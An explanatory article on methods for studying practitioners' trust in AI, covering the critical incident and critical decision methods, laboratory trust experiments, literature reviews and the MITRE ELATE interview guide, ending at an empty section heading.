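# Studying human trust in AI through interviews and observation of practitioners

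## What is trust in AI, and what makes a study of it naturalistic?

Researchers who study trust in artificial intelligence want to know when people depend on a machine's output, and whether they have good reason to. Most run short experiments, often with volunteers who have never done the job that the experiment imitates. A smaller number interview practitioners, the people who do the job for a living, about systems they have used, or watch them use one. These studies have included intelligence analysts, rail signallers, pilots and clinicians, who work in high-consequence domains, where a mistake can kill someone or cause other serious harm.

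This literature uses "AI" broadly. Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, count rule-based expert systems as well as machine learning, partly because neither they nor the users always know what is inside a given tool. Many of the field studies concern rule-based systems or machine learning from before 2025, so their findings may not carry over to the language models and agents of 2026.

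An incident in the US Navy introduces most of the field's vocabulary. Dorton and Harper heard about it from a participant in their research on intelligence work and describe it in *Trustable AI* (2021). An aircraft carrier was going through pre-deployment qualifications off the coast of Virginia. While a watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior watchstander, a sailor monitoring the ship's displays, reported a dangerous aerial threat to the Tactical Action Officer, who directs the ship's defence during a watch. The officer almost sent the whole crew to battle stations, then realised that the operating area, the range and other intelligence all ruled out the threat. The software was set to label each contact as the most dangerous type it could not exclude. The watchstander did not know about this setting, and the display gave no reason for the label.

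After the alarm, the officer lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, and the section took nearly half the deployment to regain it. Meanwhile, the watchstander had become afraid to make decisive calls.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated machinery, gives the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a machine or another person. The carrier story involves both, but the only visible loss of trust was the officer's in the sailors. Dorton and Harper do not report what the watchstander felt towards the software.

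They do report that the watchstander passed the label on. This is an example of reliance, which is what a person does with a system, whether following, checking, overriding or ignoring it. The act doesn't establish the sailor's attitude, such as too much trust in the machine. A junior sailor might well report a threat while doubting it, because keeping quiet looked like the worse risk.

Lee and See explain the gap between trust and reliance with a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain and reliance is the behaviour. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, they write. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching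 it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance.

Later research has found mismatches between stated trust and behaviour in both directions. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews many cases in which people say they trust a system and then do not use it. It also describes a newer and less explored pattern. In one cross-cultural study, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but then revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

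A questionnaire rating is therefore only limited evidence of how people will act. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system for literature reviews, 22 of 63 participants gave high ratings when asked whether they trusted its summaries without additional human checking. The researchers declined to infer that any of them would actually skip the checks.

Some philosophers argue that trust requires a trustee capable of good will or of answering to an obligation. A machine is capable of neither, they say, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI systems as things to be trusted even if the philosophers are right about the systems. The dispute matters less for field research than it seems to, because an analyst who says she stopped trusting a tool is reporting something about her work, whether or not "trust"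 is the right word.

A rival definition within psychology, which matters more in practice, equates trust with a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See avoid this definition because it can lead researchers to attribute effects to trust that come from workload or self-confidence.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

The goal in this literature is calibrated trust, trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Designers who simply maximise trust will get users who accept wrong answers. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it.

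Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call the corresponding failures of behaviour misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms often cause disuse. Dorton and Harper see a similar risk with people in the carrier case, where one false report might have made the officer hesitate over a true one from the same section.

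Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, which occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. A worst-case label may be a sensible default for a warship, but the carrier's setting raises the question of abuse because a sailor was assigned to work with the labels without knowing the rule behind them.

Good calibration requires resolution and specificity as well as the right overall amount of trust. Lee and See define resolution as how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity as whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. The carrier's software may have been good at detecting objects in the air but given the crew very little information about what they were. If so, a well-calibrated watchstander would have trusted its detections but not its identifications, and would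 have given a worst-case label more weight in contested waters than off Virginia.

People need information to trust in this discriminating way, and Lee and See sort it into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The watchstander had the output but did not know how the automation produced it, and one sentence about the setting might have been enough to explain that.

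### Where naturalistic decision-making came from

Naturalistic decision-making, a research tradition older than the interest in AI, studies how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure and uncertainty. One of its founders, the psychologist Gary Klein, describes its beginnings in *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008). Decision research up to the 1980s mostly compared people's choices with the rules of probability and expected utility. It showed that people did not follow these rules, but not what they did instead. Training methods and decision aids based on the formal models had not improved decisions, and practitioners found them cumbersome and irrelevant to their work.

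In 1985, with money from the US Army, Klein and two colleagues interviewed fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) covers 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, and 32 incidents. Each officer first described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline and picked out decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently. They identified 156 in total.

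Commanders under pressure mostly considered one option, though the team had expected them to narrow the choice to two. At over 80 percent of the decision points, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew from that what to do. Officers showed signs of comparing options side by side at fewer than 12 percent. Many did not feel that they had made decisions at all.

In one case, a firefighter led his men into a burning house and sprayed water where the fire seemed to be. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and unusually quiet. He didn't know what was happening but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers attributed his decision to a mismatch between what he perceived and the pattern he had learned from years of house fires.

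Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from such cases. In this model, an expert matches the situation to a familiar pattern, imagines carrying out the action the pattern suggests, and goes ahead if it seems to work. If it almost works, the expert adapts it. Otherwise, the expert considers the next most typical action.

The percentages in the fireground study deserve less weight than the stories. The researchers inferred many of the decision points themselves, sometimes by suggesting an option that the officer had never considered, and they did not formally check whether two coders would agree. They also set out to study how commanders decided, not to judge whether the decisions were correct. Still, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites replications of the main finding in military command, the management of offshore oil installations, and other domains.

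A disaster in 1988 turned scattered research projects into a movement. The cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried some of the US Navy's most advanced technology, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. In 1989 some 30 researchers who had been studying firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others met and found that they had separately reached much the same conclusion about experience and recognition.

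Experts can still be wrong. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed flawed intuitions, and he and Klein expected to disagree. But they agreed that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on whether the environment is regular enough to be predictable and whether the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities, not on how certain the expert feels.

The test also applies to a practitioner's sense of when to trust a tool. Someone who has used a stable system for years and regularly learns how its outputs turned out may be well calibrated. But people may feel just as sure, with less reason to, when their system changes with every update or they seldom learn the outcome.

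### Why trust researchers borrowed the methods

Dorton and Stanley turned to field methods out of frustration with lists of principles. They point out that an engineering team told to make its AI "fair and governable" would hardly know what to do differently. They proposed to start from real incidents in which people had gained or lost trust, and to generalize from them.

Another reason is that experts may struggle to explain their judgments unless they are asked about specific cases. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not tell them. When the researchers went through specific cases with them instead, they found a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the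 signs of infection in adults. Trust in a tool may well be similar, and easier to explain through a particular event than in general. The critical incident technique, an interview method that asks for one specific past event and reconstructs what happened and why, is based on that hope. Dorton and Harper were using it when they heard about the carrier.

Recent papers still argue for more work of this kind. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust too narrowly, and *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) calls for studying defence adoption of AI in the workplaces that use it. But support for these methods comes largely from people who practise them, especially Klein and Dorton, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the methods work better than the alternatives.

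### From the online experiment to observation at work

In the strict sense, a study is naturalistic if practitioners do their own work with their own tools and the researcher stages nothing. Few studies of trust fully meet that standard. How close a study comes depends on who takes part, whether the system is real, and whether the result has consequences.

| Type of study | Who takes part | System | Stakes |
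|---|---|---|---|
| Online experiment | Mostly paid volunteers | Often simulated | None beyond the fee |
| Simulator study | Practitioners, trainees or students | Real or imitated, in a staged scenario | Imitated |
| Interview about a past event | Practitioners | Real, but remembered | Real at the time |
| Observation at work | Practitioners | Real and in use | Real |

*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) is an online experiment whose participants came from Prolific, a website that supplies paid volunteers to researchers. They received $4.50 for spending about 14 minutes on a simulated workflow and rating their trust in a technician, an AI assistant and the two as a team. About a third of the studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, simulated the AI instead of using a working one.

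A study's findings can depend on who takes part. Lee and See cite work by Victor Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. A simulator lets a researcher put pilots through an emergency without endangering anyone, and researchers in the naturalistic tradition have also used realistic simulations.

Some recent studies don't fit into a single row of the table. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), workers think aloud as they use an AI agent. They all use the same agent in the same task environment, which makes them comparable but means that the researchers have staged the work. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) is closer to fieldwork. Clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics tried out AICare, a copilot that shows its reasoning. One resident raised an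 objection that a lay volunteer would be unlikely to raise, which was that AICare missed things a doctor notices at the bedside, such as swelling or a slight change in a patient's mental state.

Interviews about past events concern real systems and real stakes, but the researcher has to rely on participants' memories. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022), for example, draws on 30 incidents recounted by 29 US intelligence professionals, one of whom supplied two.

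Observation removes that obstacle, but the events a researcher wants to see may be rare. Klein's team rode along on a few fire calls and learned what the work was like, but soon decided that the data did not justify keeping observers on call for such rare events. They used interviews instead and called their approach "quasi-naturalistic", because asking an officer to reflect on his own decisions is fairly unnatural. A researcher hoping to witness something like the carrier incident could likewise watch for an entire deployment without seeing one.

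## What do laboratory experiments on trust miss, and what do they do better?

Experimenters can write a fault into the software rather than wait for an incident. They can also decide who will encounter the fault and when, and ask participants about their trust before and after. Much of the early evidence on trust in automation came from such experiments, often using simulated pasteurization plants.

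### The pasteurisation plant

In the 1980s and 1990s, Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee had people run a computer-simulated pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee rebuilt the task and described it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the start, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much as possible.

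Operators set the heater by hand, but they can run the pump either manually, by typing in a target flow rate, or automatically, with the software matching the rate to the incoming milk. The researcher measures reliance by how long the pump stays in automatic mode and how often the operator steps in. After each session, operators also rate their trust in the pump and qualities such as its predictability and dependability. Once the operators have had some training, the experimenter introduces errors, some constant and some variable.

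In 1996, Muir and Moray reported two laboratory experiments on trust in automation. When operators trusted the automation, they used it and monitored it less; otherwise they worked by hand. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated plant that had three automatic controllers. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Together with each operator's general bias for or against automation, these two ratings accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in use of the controllers. This is a very good fit, but because the model included a term for each operator's bias, the figures do not show how well trust would predict the behaviour of someone outside the experiments.

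### An online experiment from 2026

Jieun Lee's student operators spent about three hours per session on the plant, while many experiments now run online and take minutes.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, paid each participant $4.50 for about 17 minutes. The design resembles that of *Evaluative Dynamics*, the Prolific study described earlier. Each participant played a student planning a semester's courses with a human advisor, through a series of screenshots and messages. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions. In three versions, the student chose a course that broke the rules and the advisor at first failed to notice. In one of these, the advisor then found the mistake in a rule book. In another, the advisor called on an AI assistant that found it, and in the third, an AI monitoring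 the conversation flagged it unprompted. The other three versions had the same arrangements but no mistake. All six ended with a valid schedule.

Participants then rated the advisor's expertise, integrity and benevolence, their trust in everyone involved, and how likely they were to use the advisor again. The analysis covers the 157 who passed the attention checks. The advisor's mistake lowered every rating of the advisor, even though someone or something always corrected it. The AI got no credit for making the correction. Whether the advisor called on the AI or the AI stepped in by itself made no significant difference.

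The AI was never wrong, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why trust in it barely varied. The study also did not observe reliance. Participants were told to follow the guidance and could not check it, so the closest measure of behaviour was their stated intention to come back.

### Who and what the experiments include

Four reviews show how common these features are. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found 65 papers on appropriate trust, 46 with user studies. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) started with 640 articles and kept 24. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 papers that measure whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust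 in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,156 articles and analysed in detail the 128 most cited.

| Review | Participants | System and stakes | Trust or reliance over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues (46 user studies) | Non-experts in 67.4% of studies | Some element of risk in 78.3%, mostly points or bonus pay | 63% measured trust more than once |
| Bach and colleagues (24 articles) | Mostly domain experts; 4 to 129 per study, average 27 | No system proven in operation | Usually a single interaction |
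| *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (22 papers) | Lay people or crowd workers in 20 papers; average 309 per study | Simulated AI in 7 papers | Little studied |
| Benk and colleagues (128 most cited articles) | Not counted | Not counted | 68.6% measured trust once |

None of these reviews is a random sample of the field. Bach and colleagues found mostly expert participants because they accepted only studies that involved a system's intended users, and they say many of the articles they rejected did not. Seventeen of their 24 studies come from healthcare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* required quantitative measures, so it could not include studies based only on interviews. Mehrotra and colleagues found more repeated measurement than Benk and colleagues did, perhaps because researchers interested in calibration want to see how trust changes as a system gets better or worse.

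Still, there seems to be a trade-off. The studies with intended users are, on average, less than a tenth the size of those with mostly lay participants. They also tend to measure less, and 16 of the 24 used only subjective measures such as questionnaires and interviews. Convenience probably explains much of this. Every driving study that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed recruited licensed drivers, who are easy to find, but only three of the other experiments recruited experts. Only one of the 46 user studies involved an inherently risky task, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling.

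### Why the missing pieces matter

An unrealistic experiment can still give the right answer if the parts of the job it leaves out don't affect trust, but there are reasons to think that several of them do.

Bach and colleagues describe a robot meant to help people with Parkinson's disease sort their medication. It did well in tests with students but ran into many problems with patients. Patients had their own sorting routines, which varied from one person to the next, and the robot's procedure didn't match them. This left patients confused and doubtful about using it every day. The earlier tests missed the problem because students who had no pills to sort had no such routines.

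Pilots and ships' officers go through long mandatory training, which helps them anticipate what an automated system will do and notice when it does something else. A volunteer in an experiment who has only a page of instructions has much less knowledge to check an output against. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, people who lack expertise in a task rely more on AI advice, especially as the task gets harder. When crowd workers over-rely on AI in an experiment, the reason may therefore be their unfamiliarity with the task more than anything about the AI.

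The low stakes are a more basic problem, because trust by definition involves vulnerability. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that when nothing depends on the outcome, it is hard to say participants showed trust at all. A volunteer who makes a bad decision may lose points, but will not harm a patient or have to explain the decision to a supervisor or a court. Medical practitioners in the studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed said legal liability and regulators' approval would affect whether they adopted a system, but crowd workers have no reason to consider either.

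Experiments that lack the risk and time pressure of real work could overstate or understate how much people rely on automation. In one driving study in the same review, people relied on the automation significantly more when there was no risk than when the risk was high, which suggests that low-stakes experiments exaggerate reliance. But clinicians in a busy hospital may accept a recommendation because they have no time to question it, so an experiment without time pressure could understate reliance.

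Short sessions miss most of how people learn what a system can do. John Lee found that a fault affected trust over several trials, so a single rating just after a fault would miss part of the response, including any recovery. Kim and colleagues' participants were in effect giving a first impression, and someone who had seen the same AI catch 50 mistakes might well trust it more.

Experiments also tend to treat the use of AI as all or nothing. In 20 of the 22 papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and then kept or changed their answer. At work, people have other options. Bach and colleagues describe pathologists who had a map of an AI model's predictions, which its developers had made to assess the model. The pathologists used it to find areas to examine more closely and to double-check their own diagnoses. This is a sensible way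 to use an imperfect tool, but neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes it well. The pasteurisation plant study was better in this respect, because operators could switch modes whenever they liked and monitor a controller while using it.

Most reliance experiments have every participant reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Some of the studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed recommend this order as a way to prevent overreliance, so the experiments may underestimate how much people defer to a system that shows its answer first.

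Finally, most participants in laboratory experiments work alone. In the carrier incident, a label from the software reached the officer through a sailor, and the officer came to trust a whole section less. That effect could not have arisen in a study of one person using one screen. Colleagues can also make a tool more credible. Some medical practitioners said endorsement by leaders in their field would influence whether they used an AI system. Kim and colleagues include a second person, but the advisor is scripted, and the participant cannot ask anyone else for an opinion.

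### What experiments can establish

Laboratory experiments can benefit from a simple setting. Kim and colleagues chose course planning partly because its moderate stakes would keep out complications found in medicine or finance. They present the study as a test of how people assign trust, not as an estimate of how large the effects would be in a hospital.

Random assignment lets experimenters say that an advisor's mistake caused a drop in trust. Because chance decides who sees the mistake, people who were already suspicious of advisors are no more likely to be in that group. An interview cannot rule out earlier suspicion as the explanation. An analyst may sincerely say that a false alarm destroyed her trust in a tool, but perhaps she already disliked the tool and remembers the alarm because it confirmed her opinion, and nobody can find out what she would have thought without it.

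Experimenters also know the right answers, which allows them to measure whether reliance was appropriate. Overall accuracy is a poor guide. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time, a person who accepts everything it says will also be right 90 percent of the time, without having exercised any judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes two measures that look only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right:

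- Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, and asks in what share of them the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, and asks in what share of them the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always accepts the advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad will score high on both. Field researchers can rarely calculate such scores, because they would need a record of what the practitioner thought before seeing the output, as well as the correct answer, which in intelligence work may never be known.

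Experiments can also reveal things that participants would not report. Bach and colleagues cite an experiment on designs that make people think harder before accepting an AI's advice. People preferred and trusted the less demanding designs, but performed worse with them. Interviews alone would have recorded the preference and could easily have led designers to the wrong choice.

Another advantage is that other researchers can repeat an experiment, as they did with one of the best-known findings from the pasteurisation plant. Muir had borrowed a theory about close relationships between people, which holds that trust depends first on whether a partner's actions are predictable, then on whether the partner seems dependable as a person, and finally on faith that the partner will continue to care in situations that have not yet come up. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order.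 Muir and Moray found the reverse. Ratings of faith best predicted overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability. Later researchers built on this result.

Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan and found that dependability, not faith, was the best predictor from the start. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the original procedure with undergraduates and also found that faith was not the best predictor. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, then went back to the simulated plant for further tests.

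Twelve people is a small sample, but Jieun Lee had calculated that ten would give a better than 80 percent chance of detecting the early link between faith and trust if it was as strong as in the original study. The failure to detect it is therefore evidence against the original result, though small studies often overestimate effects, so the calculation may have been too optimistic. Jieun Lee suggests that people may approach machines differently now that automation is everywhere. The results could also differ by chance, since it is hard to tell from so few operators which of three related ratings best predicts trust. In a later run with engineering students, faith was the best predictor among those who felt they understood how the whole plant worked, so the order may also depend on what operators know.

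## How does an interview about a past incident work?

To learn how a fault affected trust, an interviewer has to find people who have already encountered one and keep them talking about that event. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, a handbook of interview procedures, reports that questions about a particular case have repeatedly worked better than questions about typical reasoning, as they did with the neonatal nurses. Interviewers can also show people a diagram of their supposed reasoning, but people may agree with it to please the interviewer. The critical incident technique and the related critical decision method are procedures for keeping an interview on one case.

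### The critical incident technique

The psychologist John Flanagan published the critical incident technique in 1954, but he developed it from his work for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. In one wartime study, psychologists asked pilots back from combat to recall a time they had felt acutely disoriented in the air and describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. Their answers led to recommended changes to cockpits and training. After the war, Flanagan applied the technique widely in industry.

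An incident is "critical" if it led someone to do something that mattered to the outcome, even if it was not dangerous. *Ambulance professionals' adaptations in prehospital services* (2025), a study of how ambulance crews adapt during missions, did not require that the patient be critically ill or that anything had gone wrong. A critical incident study has five steps: the researcher establishes the aim of the activity, plans what to collect and from whom, collects the incidents, analyses them, and interprets and reports the results.

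Flanagan defined an incident as an observable human activity that is complete enough in itself to support inferences about the person performing it. Trust is an attitude, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers who study trust this way are extending the technique beyond his definition. They collect accounts of what the person did and what the person felt. They may be able to check the first with a colleague or against a computer log, but nobody else can confirm the second.

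### The critical decision method

The critical decision method came out of Klein's fireground interviews, which followed Flanagan's technique only loosely. Klein and MacGregor (1988) give an early account of the method in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. By then, Klein's group had also used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers. Brown, Power and Gore (2024) explain in *Cognitive Task Analysis* that researchers use Flanagan's technique to learn what people did in an incident, and the critical decision method to learn the thinking behind it. An interviewer using the critical decision method does not judge whether the decision was right.

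The interviewer goes over the same incident four times. The first pass begins with choosing an incident in which the participant personally made decisions that affected the outcome. Klein and MacGregor usually looked for one from the previous three months that a less experienced person might have handled badly, and they welcomed mistakes. In *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015) asked ten specialists, with an average of 18.5 years' experience, for a recent case in which deciding on antibiotics had been hard. The participant then tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. Klein and MacGregor thought this made the interviewer a listener instead of an interrogator, which made people more cooperative.

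In the second pass, the interviewer tells the story back and the participant corrects it. Brown and colleagues advise interviewers to say at the outset that their notes probably contain mistakes, which makes it easier for the participant to point them out. The two then build a timeline, sometimes with sticky notes they can move around. In a study of emergency commanders by Nicola Power and Laurence Alison, the interviewer asked the commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick out the scenes it would need. The interviewer will ask about these turning points in more detail.

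The interviewer asks most of the prepared questions in the third pass. At each turning point, the interviewer asks what the participant noticed, what it seemed to mean, what the goal was and what else they could have done. The interviewer also asks about earlier experiences. For example, one fire commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

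Some questions in Hoffman's shortened version of the method are close to the subject of trust in AI. The interviewer asks when the participant looked at any guidance, how they knew whether to trust it, and whether it needed modifying. Much of the handbook draws on work with weather forecasters, whose guidance includes computer model output.

In the fourth pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. Islam and colleagues asked how the specialist would have responded if the patient had caught a different pathogen. Klein and MacGregor asked how a less experienced officer might have behaved. Brown and colleagues describe a study of intensive care referrals in which hospital consultants also said what they would do differently with hindsight and what advice they would give. Many mentioned mistakes they had seen junior doctors make, and some suggested that other departments should routinely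 ask patients about their wishes for intensive care and death. These answers are useful for design and training, but they are opinions about events that did not happen, so they are weaker evidence than the story itself.

In the carrier incident, the later passes could bring out details that a short account of the false alarm would leave out. In the third pass, an interviewer could ask the Tactical Action Officer what first made the reported threat look wrong, and whether that information had been available to the watchstander. In the fourth, the interviewer could ask what the officer would have done if the same contact had appeared in contested waters.

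The method takes time. Power and Alison's interviews with 31 participants took more than 51 hours in total, or about an hour and 40 minutes each. Interviewers also need to learn the vocabulary and procedures of the job beforehand, or they will spend the interview asking about things they could have read in a manual. Still, the method is popular. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found 36 studies that used it, more than used any other technique of its kind.

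The stories can be more persuasive than tables of results. Klein and MacGregor describe a sponsor who was considering an expert system to do the work of data analysts. The researchers gave the sponsor short case studies of what the analysts did, and the sponsor abandoned the project.

Because the method concentrates on difficult cases, it can miss ordinary work. *Designing for implementation* (2026), a study of how hospital trauma teams screen patients for partner violence, paired it with another interview technique to cover the routine parts of the job. Studies of trust in AI have the same problem, since most occasions when people rely on a tool are unremarkable. Brown and colleagues also consider interviews about past incidents a poor choice for producing generalizable knowledge or comparing two groups quantitatively.

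### The MITRE interview guide

Dorton and Stanley used a shorter interview, adapted from Flanagan's technique, to build ELATE, a list of questions for AI developers. They did the work at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They interviewed eight people who used AI in high-consequence work: four in defence and intelligence, three in aviation and one in healthcare. Each interview covered one incident and took 30 to 45 minutes. Their interview guide was a shortened version of Dorton and Harper's, leaving out some questions that had proved uninformative.

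The interviewer first asks the participant to think of an AI technology they work with and either really trust or do not trust. The interviewer then asks whether a defining event, or a series of events, caused them to gain or lose that trust. This gets to the point quickly, but it favours strong feelings and turning points. Someone whose trust grew slowly over hundreds of uneventful uses may have no incident to describe.

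The questions then fall into three groups.

**Background.** The interviewer asks what the AI does, whether the participant had a say in adopting it, how much training they received, and whether that training was enough. The AI may do the same tasks as the participant, tasks the participant used to do, or different tasks towards the same goal. The participant also says how often the task comes up and rates how critical it is from 1 to 10, where 10 means a mistake will cause death or mission failure.

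**The incident.** The interviewer asks how long ago the incident happened, then asks the participant to describe it. The description is the main question, and most of the interview should be spent on it and any follow-up questions. The participant then says whether it was clear why the AI did what it did and how the incident changed their behaviour with the AI, and rates their trust in it before and after the incident.

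Looking back on the incident, the participant rates their current trust in the AI. The interviewer asks participants who lost trust what they wish they had known that would have lessened the loss, and what it would take for them to trust the AI completely. Participants who gained trust are asked what would destroy it. When asked what it would take to trust autonomous flight software completely, one drone pilot answered, "A million [successful] flights, I guess."

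The guide has separate questions about trust and behaviour, so if a participant reports a large drop in trust but no change in use, the interviewer can immediately ask why.

The ratings are rough. The guide describes the scale as running from 1 to 10 but then defines a zero, at which the participant assumes that everything the AI does is wrong. That is a strong belief, and the scale has no obvious place for a participant who has no idea whether an output is right. Participants also give the "before" rating when they already know what happened next, and their memories may have shifted to fit. With eight participants, the ratings are probably most useful for leading into the follow-up question about why the participant chose each number.

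Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, relied less on participants' memory. In the week before a 60-minute interview, 17 software developers at a large technology company noted moments when a coding assistant had particularly satisfied, disappointed or surprised them, and sent in descriptions and screenshots. They then discussed these moments with the interviewer. The method suits a tool that people use every day better than it suits rare events such as the carrier's false alarm, and intelligence staff could hardly send a researcher screenshots of classified systems. Having to collect incidents may also have made the developers pay more attention to the tool than usual. The interviews took place in the summer of 2022 and mostly concerned an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the developer typed,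 so the findings may not apply to the coding agents of 2026.

### From a quotation to a design question

For every incident, Dorton and Stanley asked what happened that affected trust, what contributed to it, whether the developers could have done anything about those factors, and what the developers could have asked themselves that would have led them to act.

The main example comes from an interview about a system that stopped showing users the raw data when the AI was introduced. Users had watched that data for small signals the AI had missed, cases in which "something's there but it hasn't tripped the computer," as the participant put it. The change made many of them angry.

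Dorton and Stanley identified the factor as users' need to compare the AI's output with the raw data to judge how well the AI is performing. They called this item "Raw Data Inspection" and wrote two questions for developers. The first is which raw data users might rely on to check or interpret the output. The second is "How might this information be available when needed, but hidden when not?" They then merged overlapping items, sorted the remaining items into eight groups, and checked that all followed the same format. They put Raw Data Inspection in the group on how a system presents its outputs.

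Matching a quotation to a factor takes more judgement than the result suggests. ELATE also has items about involving users in development, the expectations users bring from older systems, and making users aware of updates. A reader could plausibly have put the same passage under any of these, and the choice has practical effects, since one item might lead a team to invite more users to meetings and another to redesign the display. The published passage also mentions anger but not trust. The claim that users lost trust comes from Dorton and Stanley, who had the whole interview.

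Besides the eight interviews, Dorton and Stanley drew on 29 cases from earlier publications by Dorton and colleagues, who had used nearly the same interview method. They also took 30 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced catalogue of cases in which AI systems harmed people.

| Source | Cases | Items |
|---|---|---|
| New interviews | 8 | 24 |
| Earlier publications | 29 | 34 |
| AI Incident Database | 30 | 43 |
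| Total before merging | 67 | 101 |
| Total after merging | 67 | 53 |

The new interviews yielded three items each, while the other sources yielded fewer than one and a half per case. One possible reason is that an interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which someone reading an old case cannot do. Another is that a small set of cases may contain fewer repeats. Merging removed almost half of the items, which Dorton and Stanley take as a sign of relative saturation.

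The carrier incident, one of the earlier cases, became an item called "Bias Awareness", on how users might learn about an AI's biases and default settings. That is a sensible lesson for developers, but the supervisor's absence may also have contributed to the false alarm. Developers could not control that absence, and the third of the four questions steers the analysis away from such factors. ELATE therefore lists things that developers can act on, but it is an incomplete guide to why people gain or lose trust.

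The database incidents are the least naturalistic part of the evidence. Dorton and Stanley searched the reports for mentions of trust and kept the cases where they could identify who had lost trust in which system. The people in these cases include parents whose toddlers were shown disturbing videos on YouTube and women who became pregnant after relying on a contraceptive app. Most of these people were not practitioners, and Dorton and Stanley did not interview them. The database records only harms, so it reveals little about how people gain trust. Yet it supplied more items than either of the other sources. ELATE gives an example with each item, so a team building a tool for analysts can see which items come from people who used AI at work and give those more weight.

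Dorton and Stanley suggest that development teams go through the questions with users in regular 30- to 60-minute sessions. They admit that developers could easily dismiss a question as irrelevant or answer it superficially, and that the questions don't cover what to do about the problems developers find.

### Would a second coder agree?

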